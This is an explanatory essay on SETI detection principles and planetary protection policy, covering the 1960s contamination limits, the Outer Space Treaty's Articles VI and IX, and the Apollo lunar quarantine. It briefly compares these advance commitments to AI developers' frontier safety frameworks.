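# What SETI and planetary protection protocols teach about governing unprecedented agents

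## What SETI and planetary protection rules are

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the part of astronomy that looks for signs of technology on other worlds. Planetary protection is the set of measures meant to stop spacecraft from carrying organisms harmfully between Earth and other worlds. Nobody has found an alien civilisation or a Martian microbe, yet both fields have had written rules about them for decades. Astronomers have principles for what to do if they detect a signal. Space agencies have a policy on how clean an outgoing spacecraft should be and how to contain returning material.

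SETI researchers look for technosignatures, which are observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used. They work mostly with radio telescopes, but also look for laser light and unusual heat. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the current version of the SETI Declaration, lists narrow-band radio signals, laser emission, excess infrared radiation from large-scale energy use, and artefacts among its examples. It covers the search and its aftermath, but not microbes, unidentified objects in Earth's atmosphere, or messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which means deliberately sending signals to possible civilisations before anyone has detected one.

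Planetary protection aims to prevent two kinds of contamination, which cause different harms. Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms to another world, which could mislead scientists if a later mission to Mars found bacteria from a Florida launch site and mistook them for Martian life. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that maintains the policy, states that it does not protect other worlds for their own sake. COSPAR also leaves out heritage sites and space debris. Back contamination means bringing organisms from another world to Earth, where they might harm people, animals, plants or ecosystems. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), a study that NASA commissioned, ranked the safety of Earth's biosphere above the protection of other worlds for science. At that time,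 its committee saw serious concerns only at Mars, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus.

### Who writes the rules

The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) is an independent, non-governmental organisation that dates from 1960. Its SETI Committee, which writes the SETI Declaration, dates from 1971, according to the press release *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). The IAA does not run the world's telescopes or license their use, and it cannot punish astronomers. Most of the Declaration's operative sentences use "should", and nobody signs it. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that the group revising the text considered asking organisations to sign, but preferred to treat the principles as the shared responsibility of the research community.

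The International Council for Science, a federation of scientific bodies, set up COSPAR in 1958. COSPAR's formal members are national scientific institutions and international scientific unions. It advises the United Nations' committee on outer space but is not part of the UN. Its Panel on Planetary Protection drafts the policy, and its elected Bureau must approve each change.

COSPAR has a reach that the IAA lacks because of who sits on that panel. About half the members represent the authorities responsible for treaty compliance, including the space agencies of the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and Europe, so the people who must apply the policy at home help to write it. The other half are independent scientists. The panel still has little formal power. It reviews missions only on request, and it leaves engineering to the organisation flying the spacecraft and certification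 of compliance to national or international authorities. COSPAR (2026) recommends that operators share their plans before launch and report on their procedures within six months afterwards, but it has no penalty for those that don't.

### Soft law, treaty duties and licence conditions

Soft law consists of written rules that states or professions recognise but no court enforces. The SETI Declaration and the COSPAR policy are both soft law. The SETI Declaration has no treaty behind it, while the COSPAR policy serves as a guide to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose Article IX obliges states to avoid harmful contamination. *Planetary Protection in the New Space Era* notes that the policy is older than the treaty. Its non-binding status has let COSPAR revise it as the science changed.

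When it restructured its planetary protection policy, COSPAR (2024) added the words "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard" so that nobody could describe the policy as mandatory for meeting Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. A state still has to avoid harmful contamination, but it may argue that it has done so by a method other than COSPAR's.

A licence condition applies to a particular company, and an official can refuse permission. An American company that wants to land on Mars needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The treaty binds the United States, not the company, but Article VI requires the United States to authorise and continually supervise what its private operators do in space. *Payload review and determination*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the FAA to approve a payload only if the launch would not jeopardise,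 among other things, the "international obligations of the United States". For a mission that could reach another world, the State Department reviews the plan against the treaty, often with a technical assessment from NASA. The FAA's *AC 450.31-1* (2023), an advisory circular for applicants, says operators "should use reasonable efforts" to take measures generally consistent with COSPAR's policy.

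The system for applying planetary protection rules to companies has gaps. The FAA's circular is only advice, and the FAA states in it that it will not treat a departure from the guidance as a separate ground for enforcement. The FAA can refuse a payload on treaty grounds, but only before launch. The National Academies found in 2018 that the FAA had no authority over what a company does around or on another planet once the spacecraft is on its way, and that its authority over back contamination was unclear. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) restates a finding that the requirements apply equally to government and private missions to Mars. But the lawyers Moro-Aguilar and Tennen, in *Planetary Protection*, count it as a significant gap that states have not written the COSPAR policy into their rules for private missions.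 Both can be right, because the state's duty covers all missions but the rules for passing it on to companies are incomplete.

The FAA makes no such determination for payloads that the US government owns or operates. NASA binds its own robotic missions through internal requirements, which make soft law binding within the agency and which the agency's head can rewrite.

### Agents that nobody has observed

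An unprecedented agent is something that can act or multiply, that nobody has ever observed, and whose risk cannot be estimated from past frequency. An extraterrestrial civilisation and a Martian microbe in a sample tube both fit this definition.

Earth microbes on an outgoing lander fit the description of an unprecedented agent less well, since technicians can swab the hardware and count them. The number of living organisms on a spacecraft is called its bioburden. For Mars missions, COSPAR counts only hardy organisms that survive 15 minutes at 80°C and then grow in a culture dish at 32°C over 72 hours. Their behaviour on Mars has no precedent, and neither does any native life they might meet there. Forward contamination is still the easiest of these problems to regulate, because technicians can measure the bioburden before launch.

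If an event has a chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So *n* trials without an accident give 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below roughly 3/*n*. No spacecraft has yet brought samples back from Mars, so for that kind of mission *n* is zero and experience puts no upper limit on the risk.

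The situation is only a little better for outgoing missions. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update To The Mars Planetary Protection Policy* (Cowing, 2026) reports a proposed limit of one chance in 10,000 of a contamination event per mission. Confirming by experience alone that missions meet this limit would take about 30,000 clean missions and some way of knowing they were clean. Humanity has sent fewer than a hundred spacecraft to Mars.

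Engineers work around this by splitting the risk into steps. For an ice-covered moon, COSPAR asks for an estimate of how many organisms leave Earth, what share survive the cruise and landing, and how likely the survivors are to reach somewhere warm enough and multiply. Engineers estimate the first figure from swabs of the spacecraft, and laboratory work can inform the survival rates. The chance of growth under the ice is a judgement, and calculating the final product to more decimal places doesn't change that.

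### Why people write the rules early, and why such rules are hard to test

Waiting for experience looks reckless when there is no record of how often an event occurs, particularly if the first one may be irreversible. Nobody can recall a radio message or sterilise a planet once it has been contaminated. The people deciding will also be under pressure, because a team that believes it has found a signal will want the credit and reporters will be calling. An advance commitment is a rule adopted before the event it governs, meant to bind the people who will then face that pressure.

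COSPAR's policy places Mars samples under restricted Earth return, which means that they must stay contained until tests show them to be safe. If containment seems to have failed during the return trip and sterilisation is impossible, the spacecraft should not be allowed to return to the Earth or the Moon. An agency with years of work aboard would find that decision very hard to make at the time. The rule is much easier to accept in advance, when no one knows whose samples will be at stake. But that ease is also a reason to doubt the commitment, because agencies that gave up nothing to make it may not keep it when it first requires a real sacrifice.

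It is difficult to find out whether a rule would survive the event it was written for. If the event never comes, the rule never fails, but that doesn't show it would work. The people who write the rule also have to guess at the properties of the thing they are regulating. COSPAR concedes in a note to its requirement for biohazard testing that a universal test "might not be credible" without evidence of life from the samples themselves, and that more realistic protocols will have to wait for studies of a detected life form.

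A numerical limit can also stay in use after the reason for it no longer applies. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a directive that COSPAR's original limit of one in 10,000 reflected only what dry-heat sterilisation could then achieve (Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). He was arguing for changing the rules, so his claim needs checking against the 1960s record. If it is correct, the limit was set without anyone showing that it was either safe or stricter than necessary.

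### Three questions for each episode

Whether a rule was followed, whether anyone could enforce it, and who disputed it are separate questions. For example, the National Academies concluded in 2018 that spacefaring nations had "largely complied" with COSPAR's guidelines, although the guidelines were not legally binding. This is evidence that soft law can work, but it comes from a period when a few government agencies flew nearly all the relevant missions and employed scientists who wanted Mars kept clean.

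If no alien signal has been detected, a ban on replying to one is untested and can't be counted as followed. A rule is enforced only if somebody could have stopped the act or penalized it afterwards. Embarrassment among colleagues has some effect, but it isn't enforcement. Critics of a rule may reject the facts, the number in the rule, or the right of its authors to set one, and these disputes should be distinguished. Russia's 2011 Phobos-Grunt probe shows how hard a case can be to classify. Some scientists and lawyers said that it violated COSPAR's guidelines and even Article IX. It launched anyway but failed to leave Earth orbit, so nobody learned whether the alleged violation would have done any harm.

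People who work on AI governance look at these cases because they face a similar problem in drafting rules. Advanced AI systems can act and can run as many copies at once, and no system had shown some of the capabilities that most worry researchers when companies began writing rules about them. Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. These policies commit firms in advance, though keeping to them may later mean holding back a profitable product. SETI is a profession trying to bind itself without state backing, while planetary protection is a voluntary standard backed by a treaty and some licensing. Neither is a close match, because AI developers build the agent themselves, can experiment on it before release, and face far more commercial pressure than radio astronomers do.

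### Timeline

- 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite.
- 1958: The International Council for Science establishes COSPAR.
- 1964: COSPAR passes the contamination resolutions that its policy still cites.
- January 1967: States begin signing the Outer Space Treaty.
- 1967: Jocelyn Bell detects a regular radio pulse, which turns out to come from a pulsar, a spinning stellar remnant.
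- July 1969: NASA quarantines the Apollo 11 crew and their Moon rocks.
- 1974: Astronomers send a radio message to a star cluster from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico.
- 1976: Two heat-sterilised Viking landers reach Mars.
- 1984: COSPAR adopts a system of mission categories.
- 1989: The IAA adopts the first SETI Declaration.
- 1995: The IAA's SETI Committee drafts principles on sending messages.
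- 1997: SETI astronomers pursue a promising signal that comes from a solar observatory spacecraft.
- 2010: The IAA's SETI Committee shortens and updates the Declaration.
- 2011: Phobos-Grunt launches and fails to leave Earth orbit.
- December 2020: The press reports a candidate signal, BLC1, which researchers later attribute to human interference.
- 2023: The AI developer Anthropic publishes a frontier safety framework.
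- November 2025: COSPAR's Bureau approves new rules for ice-covered worlds.
- June 2026: The IAA issues a rewritten SETI Declaration.
- September 2026: Isaacman orders a revision of NASA's planetary protection rules.
- 29 September 2026: COSPAR's panel endorses a risk-based option for Mars missions, subject to the Bureau's approval.
- September to November 2026: NASA (2026) schedules a specialist team, M-FORCE, to review the contamination limits for Mars.

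## 1957–1967: Numerical limits on contaminating other worlds

### The alarm after Sputnik

People began to worry about contaminating other worlds shortly before spaceflight began. The International Astronautical Federation, an association of space societies, raised the issue at its 1956 congress in Rome, according to Meltzer's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), a history published by NASA. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg did more than anyone to turn this worry into policy.

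On 6 November 1957, a month after Sputnik, Lederberg had dinner in Calcutta with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. There was a lunar eclipse, and Haldane remarked that the Soviets might mark the fortieth anniversary of their revolution by planting a red star on the Moon. They worked out that a thermonuclear explosion there might be visible from Earth. In *Sputnik + 30*, Lederberg (1987) recalled being very depressed that they had to consider this at all. He expected the first probes to crash and governments to care more about propaganda than about what the crashes might spoil. That December he sent memoranda to about a dozen prominent scientists, including the president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In February 1958 the Academy's council asked the International Council of Scientific Unions, the federation that later founded COSPAR, to act. The federation created a temporary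 Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration, known as CETEX.

CETEX met in The Hague in May 1958. Its members thought no known Earth organism could grow on the Moon, but they wanted launching nations to confine landings to a few areas so that any chemical contamination stayed local. They believed Mars had enough water, nitrogen and sunlight for Earth microbes to grow, and recommended sterilising anything that might land there, even by accident. They also noticed that one experiment could ruin another. Seismologists could learn about the Moon's interior from a nuclear explosion there, but the radioactive products might spread over the whole surface and permanently confuse chemical studies.

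Most of these early arguments were about protecting science. In *Moondust*, Lederberg and Cowie (1958) supposed that the Moon's dust held an undisturbed record of cosmic history that would be as useful for studying life's chemical origins as fossils are for studying its later evolution. Lederberg later conceded that they had picked the wrong place to look.

CETEX lacked the data to write a full code of conduct, and in March 1959 it handed the problem to COSPAR. By then, Soviet delegates had objected to COSPAR's Western majority and threatened to leave. They stayed after a compromise opened membership to any nation active in space and gave each superpower a permanent vice-president.

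In the United States the Academy set up a Space Science Board to advise the government, and Lederberg led its work on contamination. In September 1959 the board told NASA that sterilising spacecraft was feasible. A month later Abe Silverstein, who directed NASA's spaceflight programmes, ordered that payloads which might hit a celestial body "must be sterilized before launching". Some NASA scientists doubted this made sense. Leslie Meredith, at the Goddard Space Flight Center, asked what would be gained by cleaning the rest of a probe if the insides of its transistors and relays stayed dirty.

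### Ranger and the cost of heat

Silverstein's order reached the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) too late to shape the design of Ranger, a series of probes bound for the Moon. Sterilising a spacecraft means treating its interior as well as its surface, because it may break open in a crash. Army biologists at Fort Detrick in Maryland found live microbes inside capacitors and resistors fresh from the factory. Sterilising gas could not reach these microbes, and enough radiation to kill them would damage the electronics.

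Heat was the remaining option, so Ranger's engineers baked components at 125°C for 24 hours. Electrical parts often failed above that temperature, and some organisms survived below it. George Hobby, a JPL biologist, estimated that about 85% of the electronic components would survive. Technicians then assembled the probe and spent months testing it, taking it apart and repairing it, which let microbes back in. They wiped it with alcohol and, shortly before launch, filled the rocket's nose cone with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, for 11 hours. If a late repair broke the seal, they had to repeat the gas treatment and might miss the launch window. Ranger's project manager, James Burke, ranked reliability first and sterilisation fourteenth among the project's 16 competing requirements.

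The first five Rangers all failed between August 1961 and October 1962, and officials and reporters blamed sterilisation for at least some of the losses. The record doesn't settle whether they were right. NASA had sterilised Rangers 3, 4 and 5 with heat and gas, but Rangers 1 and 2 failed without that treatment. Ranger 6, which flew in 1964 after NASA had dropped the heat requirement, also failed. Harris (2023), in *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier*, notes that only Rangers 7 to 9 succeeded. Heat may well have weakened some parts, but because Rangers also failed without heat treatment, the losses are poor evidence that heat was the main cause.

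NASA told JPL to stop heating Ranger components by November 1962, later gave up the gas treatment too, and made the change official in September 1963. The reasons were both scientific and political. Few biologists thought anything from Earth could multiply on the Moon, and President Kennedy had promised to land a man there, which ruled out full sterilisation because astronauts cannot be sterilised. NASA now aimed to prevent "widespread or excessive contamination" of the Moon, but kept its stricter rules for planets. The first real test of a contamination rule ended with NASA relaxing it, under pressure from failures that the rule may not have caused.

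### The 1964 limits

Ranger also showed that nobody could promise to kill every microbe on a spacecraft. Scientists had begun to talk about acceptable probabilities instead. At a NASA conference in July 1962, L. D. Jaffe of JPL estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving aboard to about 1 in 10,000, and the participants adopted this as their goal for planetary flights.

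Jaffe, for example, put the chance that a microbe would find somewhere to grow on Venus at 1 in 1,000. Dividing the 1 in 10,000 goal by that figure meant that a mission could run a 1 in 10 risk of releasing living organisms into the Venusian atmosphere and still meet the goal.

COSPAR set its own limits after a panel of specialists met in Florence in May 1964, with the American astronomer Carl Sagan as its rapporteur. COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets* (1964) contains the panel's report, which proposed two limits for about a decade of exploration:

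- The chance that a spacecraft meant to land carries even one viable organism must be below 1 in 10,000.
- The chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter hits the planet by accident must be below 3 in 100,000.

The panel argued for strictness because a contaminated probe sent to measure rocks could ruin every later search for life, while biological experiments rarely spoil later physical ones. To show how far a small mistake might go, the panel imagined one organism that divides every 30 days and never dies. Eight years allow about 97 doublings, which gives roughly 10²⁹ cells, close to what the panel took to be the bacterial population of the Earth. No real population grows without limits, and the panel offered this only as an illustration.

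The panel also applied the Martian standard to Venus, since it could not rule out growth in the clouds. Lunar landers needed only clean assembly and a final gas treatment, but drills meant for deep below the surface needed rigorous sterilisation. The panel reported to COSPAR's Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments, which wanted to go further. The group asked COSPAR's leadership to request that the United Nations declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", and to recommend that nations send only flybys there for the time being.

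Documents from these years partly support the claim in Isaacman's 2026 directive that the 1 in 10,000 limit reflected only the reach of dry-heat sterilisation. The number entered the discussion in 1962 as an estimate of what the best methods could do, and the Florence panel said it had weighed acceptable risk so that exploration would not become "impossibly difficult". But the panel also worked backwards from a goal, which Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) describe in *Contamination of Mars* as a 99.9% chance of completing a large programme of biological experiments before anyone contaminated the planet. Each member present gave a best estimate for every quantity in the calculation, and the group repeated the exercise until it settled on a figure. The Soviet member, the microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii, was ill and gave no estimates.

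Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman had supplied the method. They assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments on Mars, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. At 3 in 100,000 each, 30 flybys and orbiters would together have just under a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental hit, about the total risk the scientists would accept. The limits were therefore based on more than how well ovens could sterilize spacecraft, but the reasoning behind them assumed a fleet that was never launched.

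### The contamination formula

COSPAR's practice of splitting the risk into steps goes back to the 1960s. One of its working committees wrote the steps down as a product in London in 1967, and Lawrence Hall, who ran NASA's quarantine programme, set out the terms (Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*). With his three survival terms combined into one, the formula is:

*P* = *N* × *R* × *S* × *G*

- *P* is the probability that the mission contaminates the planet.
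- *N* is the number of living organisms on the spacecraft at launch, after any sterilisation.
- *R* is the chance that an organism gets out of the hardware alive, onto the surface or into the atmosphere.
- *S* is the chance that it survives the vacuum and temperatures of space, ultraviolet light, and the heat of entry.
- *G* is the chance that a living organism, set down at random, grows and multiplies there.

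Hall's version repeats the calculation for each source of microbes and adds up the results. For a flyby, the National Academies' version includes the chance of hitting the planet. Multiplying by *N* is an approximation. If each organism independently has a chance *q* of starting a colony, the exact chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which is close to *Nq* only when *Nq* is far below 1.

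Suppose a hypothetical lander carries 300,000 organisms. If 1 in 1,000 gets out, 1 in 1,000 of those survives, and 1 in 100,000 of the survivors can grow on Mars, the estimated chance of contamination is 3 in a million, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If a biologist then argues that the chance of growth is really 1 in 1,000, the estimate for the same spacecraft rises to 3 in 10,000, which breaks the limit. The engineers would have to remove two-thirds of the organisms to meet it.

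Researchers could at least work on the other factors. Boeing fired pellets of contaminated spacecraft material at high speed and sandblasted others to see how many microbes came out. JPL kept microbes in simulated space conditions for up to 180 days and found that vacuum and temperature did not reliably kill them. Even the number of organisms on board was uncertain. Estimates for a landing capsule like that of Viking, NASA's 1970s Mars lander, ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion. Killing 90% of spores sealed in plastic took up to five hours at 125°C. The high estimate was 10,000 times the low one and would require four more such reductions, so the heating time for the capsule was uncertain by up to about 20 hours.

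Scientists had no Martian soil to test when estimating the probability that microbes would grow on Mars. Soviet researchers found that some desert organisms could grow under simulated Martian conditions at a relative humidity as low as 3.8%, but nobody knew where on Mars humidity reached that level. In 1970 the Space Science Board recommended using a probability of 1 in 10,000 and admitted that this figure reflected incomplete knowledge. According to the National Academies, estimates published between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Whether a mission met the contamination limit could therefore depend on which estimate the agency chose.

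Norman Horowitz, a Caltech geneticist who belonged to Lederberg's advisory group, drew the opposite lesson from multiplying small chances. He and two colleagues argued in 1967 that microbes sealed inside a lander would almost never get out and that any that did would almost never grow, so cleaning the surfaces was enough. Sagan and colleagues replied that the relevant probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. They suggested that thin films of water might form on Mars for minutes each morning, and cited experiments in which microbes grew with only 15 minutes of liquid water a day. They placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted looser standards. The formula showed exactly which numbers the two sides disagreed about, but it could not settle the dispute because it depended on those numbers.

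### A risk allowance shared among nations

In May 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee proposed a limit on contamination itself. Missions by all nations combined should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet of biological interest during the period of biological exploration, the years in which the planet was to stay clean. COSPAR expected this period to last 20 years and include about 100 missions, so the limit allowed an average chance of 1 in 100,000 per mission.

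Accounts differ on when this replaced the 1964 limits. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) gives 1967, the year NASA wrote the figure into a directive. Their 2018 review of how planetary protection policy develops gives 1969, when COSPAR reaffirmed the limit at a meeting in Prague. COSPAR kept a numerical limit until it switched to mission categories in 1984, and in 2026 its panel endorsed a return to one for Mars.

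COSPAR split the allowance among countries. According to Meltzer, the United States and the Soviet Union each got 4.4 in 10,000 and all other countries combined got 1.2 in 10,000, for a total of 1 in 1,000. NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, counted for 4.5 in 100,000. The two Viking missions started with 7.2 in 100,000 each, and the officer later raised this to a combined 2 in 10,000 because earlier Mariner flights had gone well. The invented lander above would have used more than two-thirds of the American share under the more pessimistic estimate of growth.

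The arrangement resembles a pollution quota. Its advantage was that each nation could decide which missions deserved the most risk, and cheap precautions on a flyby could leave more room for a lander. But an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, whereas these shares were portions of a risk that each nation calculated for itself.

### Checking Soviet compliance

The United States published details of how it built its spacecraft, while the Soviet Union said it decontaminated its own but gave few details. But outsiders could track a probe by radio and infer something from its course about the precautions its designers had taken.

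A mission to a planet often had two parts, a sterilised capsule meant to land and an unsterilised carrier, called the bus, meant to miss. One method aims both at the planet, releases the capsule and then steers the bus away. If contact is lost before the bus is steered away, it hits the planet. The safer method aims both to miss and gives the capsule a small engine to steer itself in, so that both fly past if something fails. This requires extra equipment and costs more. Soviet planners used the first, cheaper method, without a backup rocket to push the bus clear.

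Zond 2 left for Mars in November 1964, six months after COSPAR's consultative group had urged nations to send only flybys. The Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England tracked it until at least mid-February 1965 and found that it appeared to be on a collision course. A senior Soviet scientist, M. V. Keldysh, said it would miss by 1,500 kilometres, which was within the observatory's margin of error. Western analysts noticed that the trajectory kept the approach speed low, which makes little sense for a flyby but helps a capsule send back data before it hits. They suspected that Zond 2 carried a capsule meant to hit Mars, and that only the bus carrying it was meant to miss.

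Venera 3 reached Venus on 1 March 1966, after controllers had lost contact. The Soviets said that they had thoroughly sterilised the lander but did not explain how, and they made no such claim for the bus that carried it. American scientists concluded that both had probably crashed. Tracking had shown where the spacecraft went, but other countries had to rely on Soviet assurances to judge how many microbes were aboard.

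The American scientists Bruce Murray, Merton Davies and Phillip Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that the United States should change its policy, because no American precaution could push the risk below what Soviet flights had already caused. They wanted the United States to press the Soviet Union for details of its sterilisation methods and to set the American contribution to the risk at some fraction of the Soviet one. If the Soviet Union refused, they said, American engineers should have more freedom and cheaper sterilisation.

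Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg answered by analogy that one person throwing a lighted match into a dry forest does not justify the next person throwing in more, because the first match may go out and a later one may start a fire. They suggested giving the Soviets batteries that could withstand sterilisation, and hoped that a credible American policy would make Soviet scientists take the problem more seriously.

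Murray and his colleagues would have needed near certainty that Mars was already contaminated to show that precautions were pointless, and a disputed trajectory was far too weak as evidence for that. If, to invent a figure, there was a 10% chance that the Soviets had already contaminated Mars, American precautions would be useless in that case but as valuable as before in the other 90%, so their expected value would fall by a tenth. Murray and his colleagues had a stronger case in arguing that a shared limit means little when one party's compliance is unknown.

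### Articles VI and IX of the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty gave the concern about contamination a legal basis in 1967. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and the American draft that June contained the language on harmful contamination that became part of Article IX. The article requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", to avoid adverse changes to the Earth from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt appropriate measures "where necessary".

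The treaty binds the states that have joined it, 112 at the end of 2022. It applies to companies and universities only through the supervision Article VI requires of each state. A state that exceeded its share of COSPAR's 1 in 1,000 allowance would not have broken the treaty for that reason alone.

The treaty does not define "harmful contamination." Meltzer asks whether it means harm to a planet's ecology or only to scientific work. Suppose a probe leaves dormant spores on Mars, and they never grow. They may do no harm to native life, but they could harm research by misleading scientists for years if a later instrument picks them up. The article also sets no threshold for how much contamination counts and no end date for the duty to avoid it.

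The duty to consult applies only when a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals "would cause potentially harmful interference with" other states' peaceful activities in space. The state planning the mission makes the first judgement. The National Academies trace the phrase to disputes such as the one over Project West Ford, in which the United States put millions of tiny copper wires into orbit to reflect radio signals. The duty would seem to cover a badly cleaned lander heading for a site where another country plans to look for life. It arguably would not cover one heading for a world that nobody else plans to visit, although the separate duty to avoid harmful contamination would still apply.

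A state that suspects another of planning something harmful may also request consultations. This gave Washington a formal way to raise the kind of questions it had asked about Zond 2 and Venera 3, which both flew before the treaty. The National Academies found no serious disagreement between states over the contamination provisions in the treaty's first fifty years. But states would have struggled to prove a breach, since Article IX gives them no right to inspect another country's spacecraft before launch. It also gives them no power to stop the launch.

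## 1963–1971: The Apollo quarantine

### How a remote danger reached the flight plan

American officials argued about germs from the Moon for years before the Outer Space Treaty made back contamination a legal matter. In 1960 the Space Science Board advised NASA and other agencies to form a committee on interplanetary quarantine. Its members thought cold, vacuum and shelter from radiation might preserve microbes just below the lunar surface. In 1962 the board wrote that it could conceive of "no more tragically ironic consequence of our search for extraterrestrial life" than a destructive organism loose on Earth. It recommended quarantining astronauts and their samples, but NASA did little about this or its 1960 advice.

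In April 1963 Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine asked NASA officials at a budget hearing whether the Moon posed a biological threat. They promised to study the question, but Meltzer found that they did not, because managers considered the danger too remote. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), officials assumed that any lunar life would lie deep underground, and the first crews would dig only four to six inches.

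NASA's engineers in Houston started planning a laboratory to protect Moon rocks from contamination on Earth. In February 1964 they proposed a single clean room about ten feet square. That July the Space Science Board brought NASA together with the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture, the National Institutes of Health and the Army's biological laboratories for a two-day conference. The participants thought life on the Moon extremely unlikely but could not rule it out. They warned that a lunar organism might kill Earth life directly, or thrive here and overgrow everything else, as crabgrass takes over a lawn.

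They recommended isolating everything that came back, keeping the samples behind "absolute biological barriers" and, with no known incubation period to work from, holding the astronauts for at least three weeks. Some in the group preferred four or five weeks, and a later NASA committee proposed thirty days.

NASA accepted the recommendations, which made the clean room much harder to design. It now had to protect the rocks from Earth's microbes and the Earth from any lunar microbes, while scientists worked inside. The estimated cost rose above $23 million before planners cut it back.

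### The agencies' power to say no

The conference could only give advice, but several of the agencies that attended or followed it had powers under laws that Congress had written without the Moon in mind. The Public Health Service could make and enforce rules to keep communicable diseases out of the United States. The Department of Agriculture claimed authority over anything that might threaten plants, and the Department of the Interior had a duty to protect fish and wildlife.

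In 1965 James Goddard, who ran the Public Health Service's Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, told NASA that officials would not let the astronauts into the country unless the agency drastically changed its plans for recovering them at sea. He thought a proper quarantine programme might cost $50 million and last four years. According to the National Research Council's *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* (2002), the requirement that the splashdown not contaminate the ocean dates from these talks. NASA's managers conceded that they were "morally obligated" to prevent contamination and began revising their plans.

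In early 1966 the government created the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, with members from the health, agriculture and interior departments, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. NASA had proposed an advisory committee, but the regulatory agencies insisted on dropping the word "advisory". David Sencer, Goddard's successor in Atlanta, became chairman.

NASA and the regulators then argued for more than eighteen months over who had the final say. In an agreement signed on 24 August 1967, the regulators promised to take no action that might affect the lunar programme without the "unanimous recommendation of the agencies represented on the Committee". NASA was one of those agencies, so it could now veto any decision to refuse its astronauts entry. In return, it promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless the safe conduct of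 the mission required otherwise. Carter points out that NASA could have stretched this exception to cover almost anything.

The regulators kept some influence because NASA still needed them to certify the laboratory, and they would decide jointly with NASA's administrator when to release the crew. But they had given up the power to act alone, which had made NASA listen in 1965.

### The vote for the laboratory

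In February 1966 a House subcommittee turned down NASA's request for $9.1 million to build the Lunar Receiving Laboratory. James Fulton of Pennsylvania, the leading opponent, thought NASA was duplicating existing facilities. NASA surveyed other laboratories again, reported that none would do without extensive changes, and got a second hearing in March.

George Mueller, who headed NASA's manned spaceflight office, testified at that hearing that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing he put it at one in a billion. He attributed both figures to biologists, but no one had obtained a lunar sample between the hearings that could explain the difference.

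The House approved the full sum on 3 May by 349 votes to 10, as part of a bill covering NASA's whole programme, so the margin is weak evidence of how seriously members took the risk of germs from the Moon. After the Senate asked for cuts, Congress settled on $8.1 million and released it in August. Carter notes that no member was willing to oppose on the record a building meant to protect the Earth. Support from the Public Health Service, which had caused NASA a lot of trouble, also helped secure the money.

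### The quarantine, step by step

The original plan was to lift the closed capsule onto an aircraft carrier and connect it to a sealed shelter. In October 1966 planners learned that no carrier in the American fleet had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside. The astronauts would have to climb out while it floated. By May 1969 the plan for Apollo 11 had these steps:

1. Before leaving lunar orbit, the two astronauts who had walked on the Moon would brush off their suits, discard equipment they no longer needed and vacuum the landing craft. They would keep the air pressure higher in the command module, the capsule that would bring them home, so that dust would not drift into it. On the three-day return they would vacuum the capsule while filters cleaned its air.
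2. After splashdown, swimmers would pass in biological isolation garments, whose respirators could stop 99.98% of particles 0.3 microns across. They would disinfect the area around the hatch and the raft.
3. A helicopter would take the crew to the carrier, where they would enter the Mobile Quarantine Facility, a converted Airstream trailer that could isolate six people for ten days. It would travel by ship to Hawaii, by plane to Houston and by truck to the laboratory.
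4. The crew would stay in isolation until 21 days after their first exposure to lunar material, provided that the biological tests found nothing.

Besides examining the samples under a microscope, technicians would try to grow organisms from them with and without oxygen. They would also expose plants, eggs, tissue cultures, amphibians, invertebrates, and ordinary and germ-free animals to lunar material and watch for harm. The committee's 1967 protocol would have used up 1.2 kilograms of rock and soil, about 5% of the expected collection, and geologists complained that it wasted precious material.

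To simplify the work, the committee decided to search only for infectious organisms, not for life in general. This addressed the first danger described at the 1964 conference better than the second, because an organism that infected nothing but slowly outgrew Earth's own microbes might have passed a three-week test for disease.

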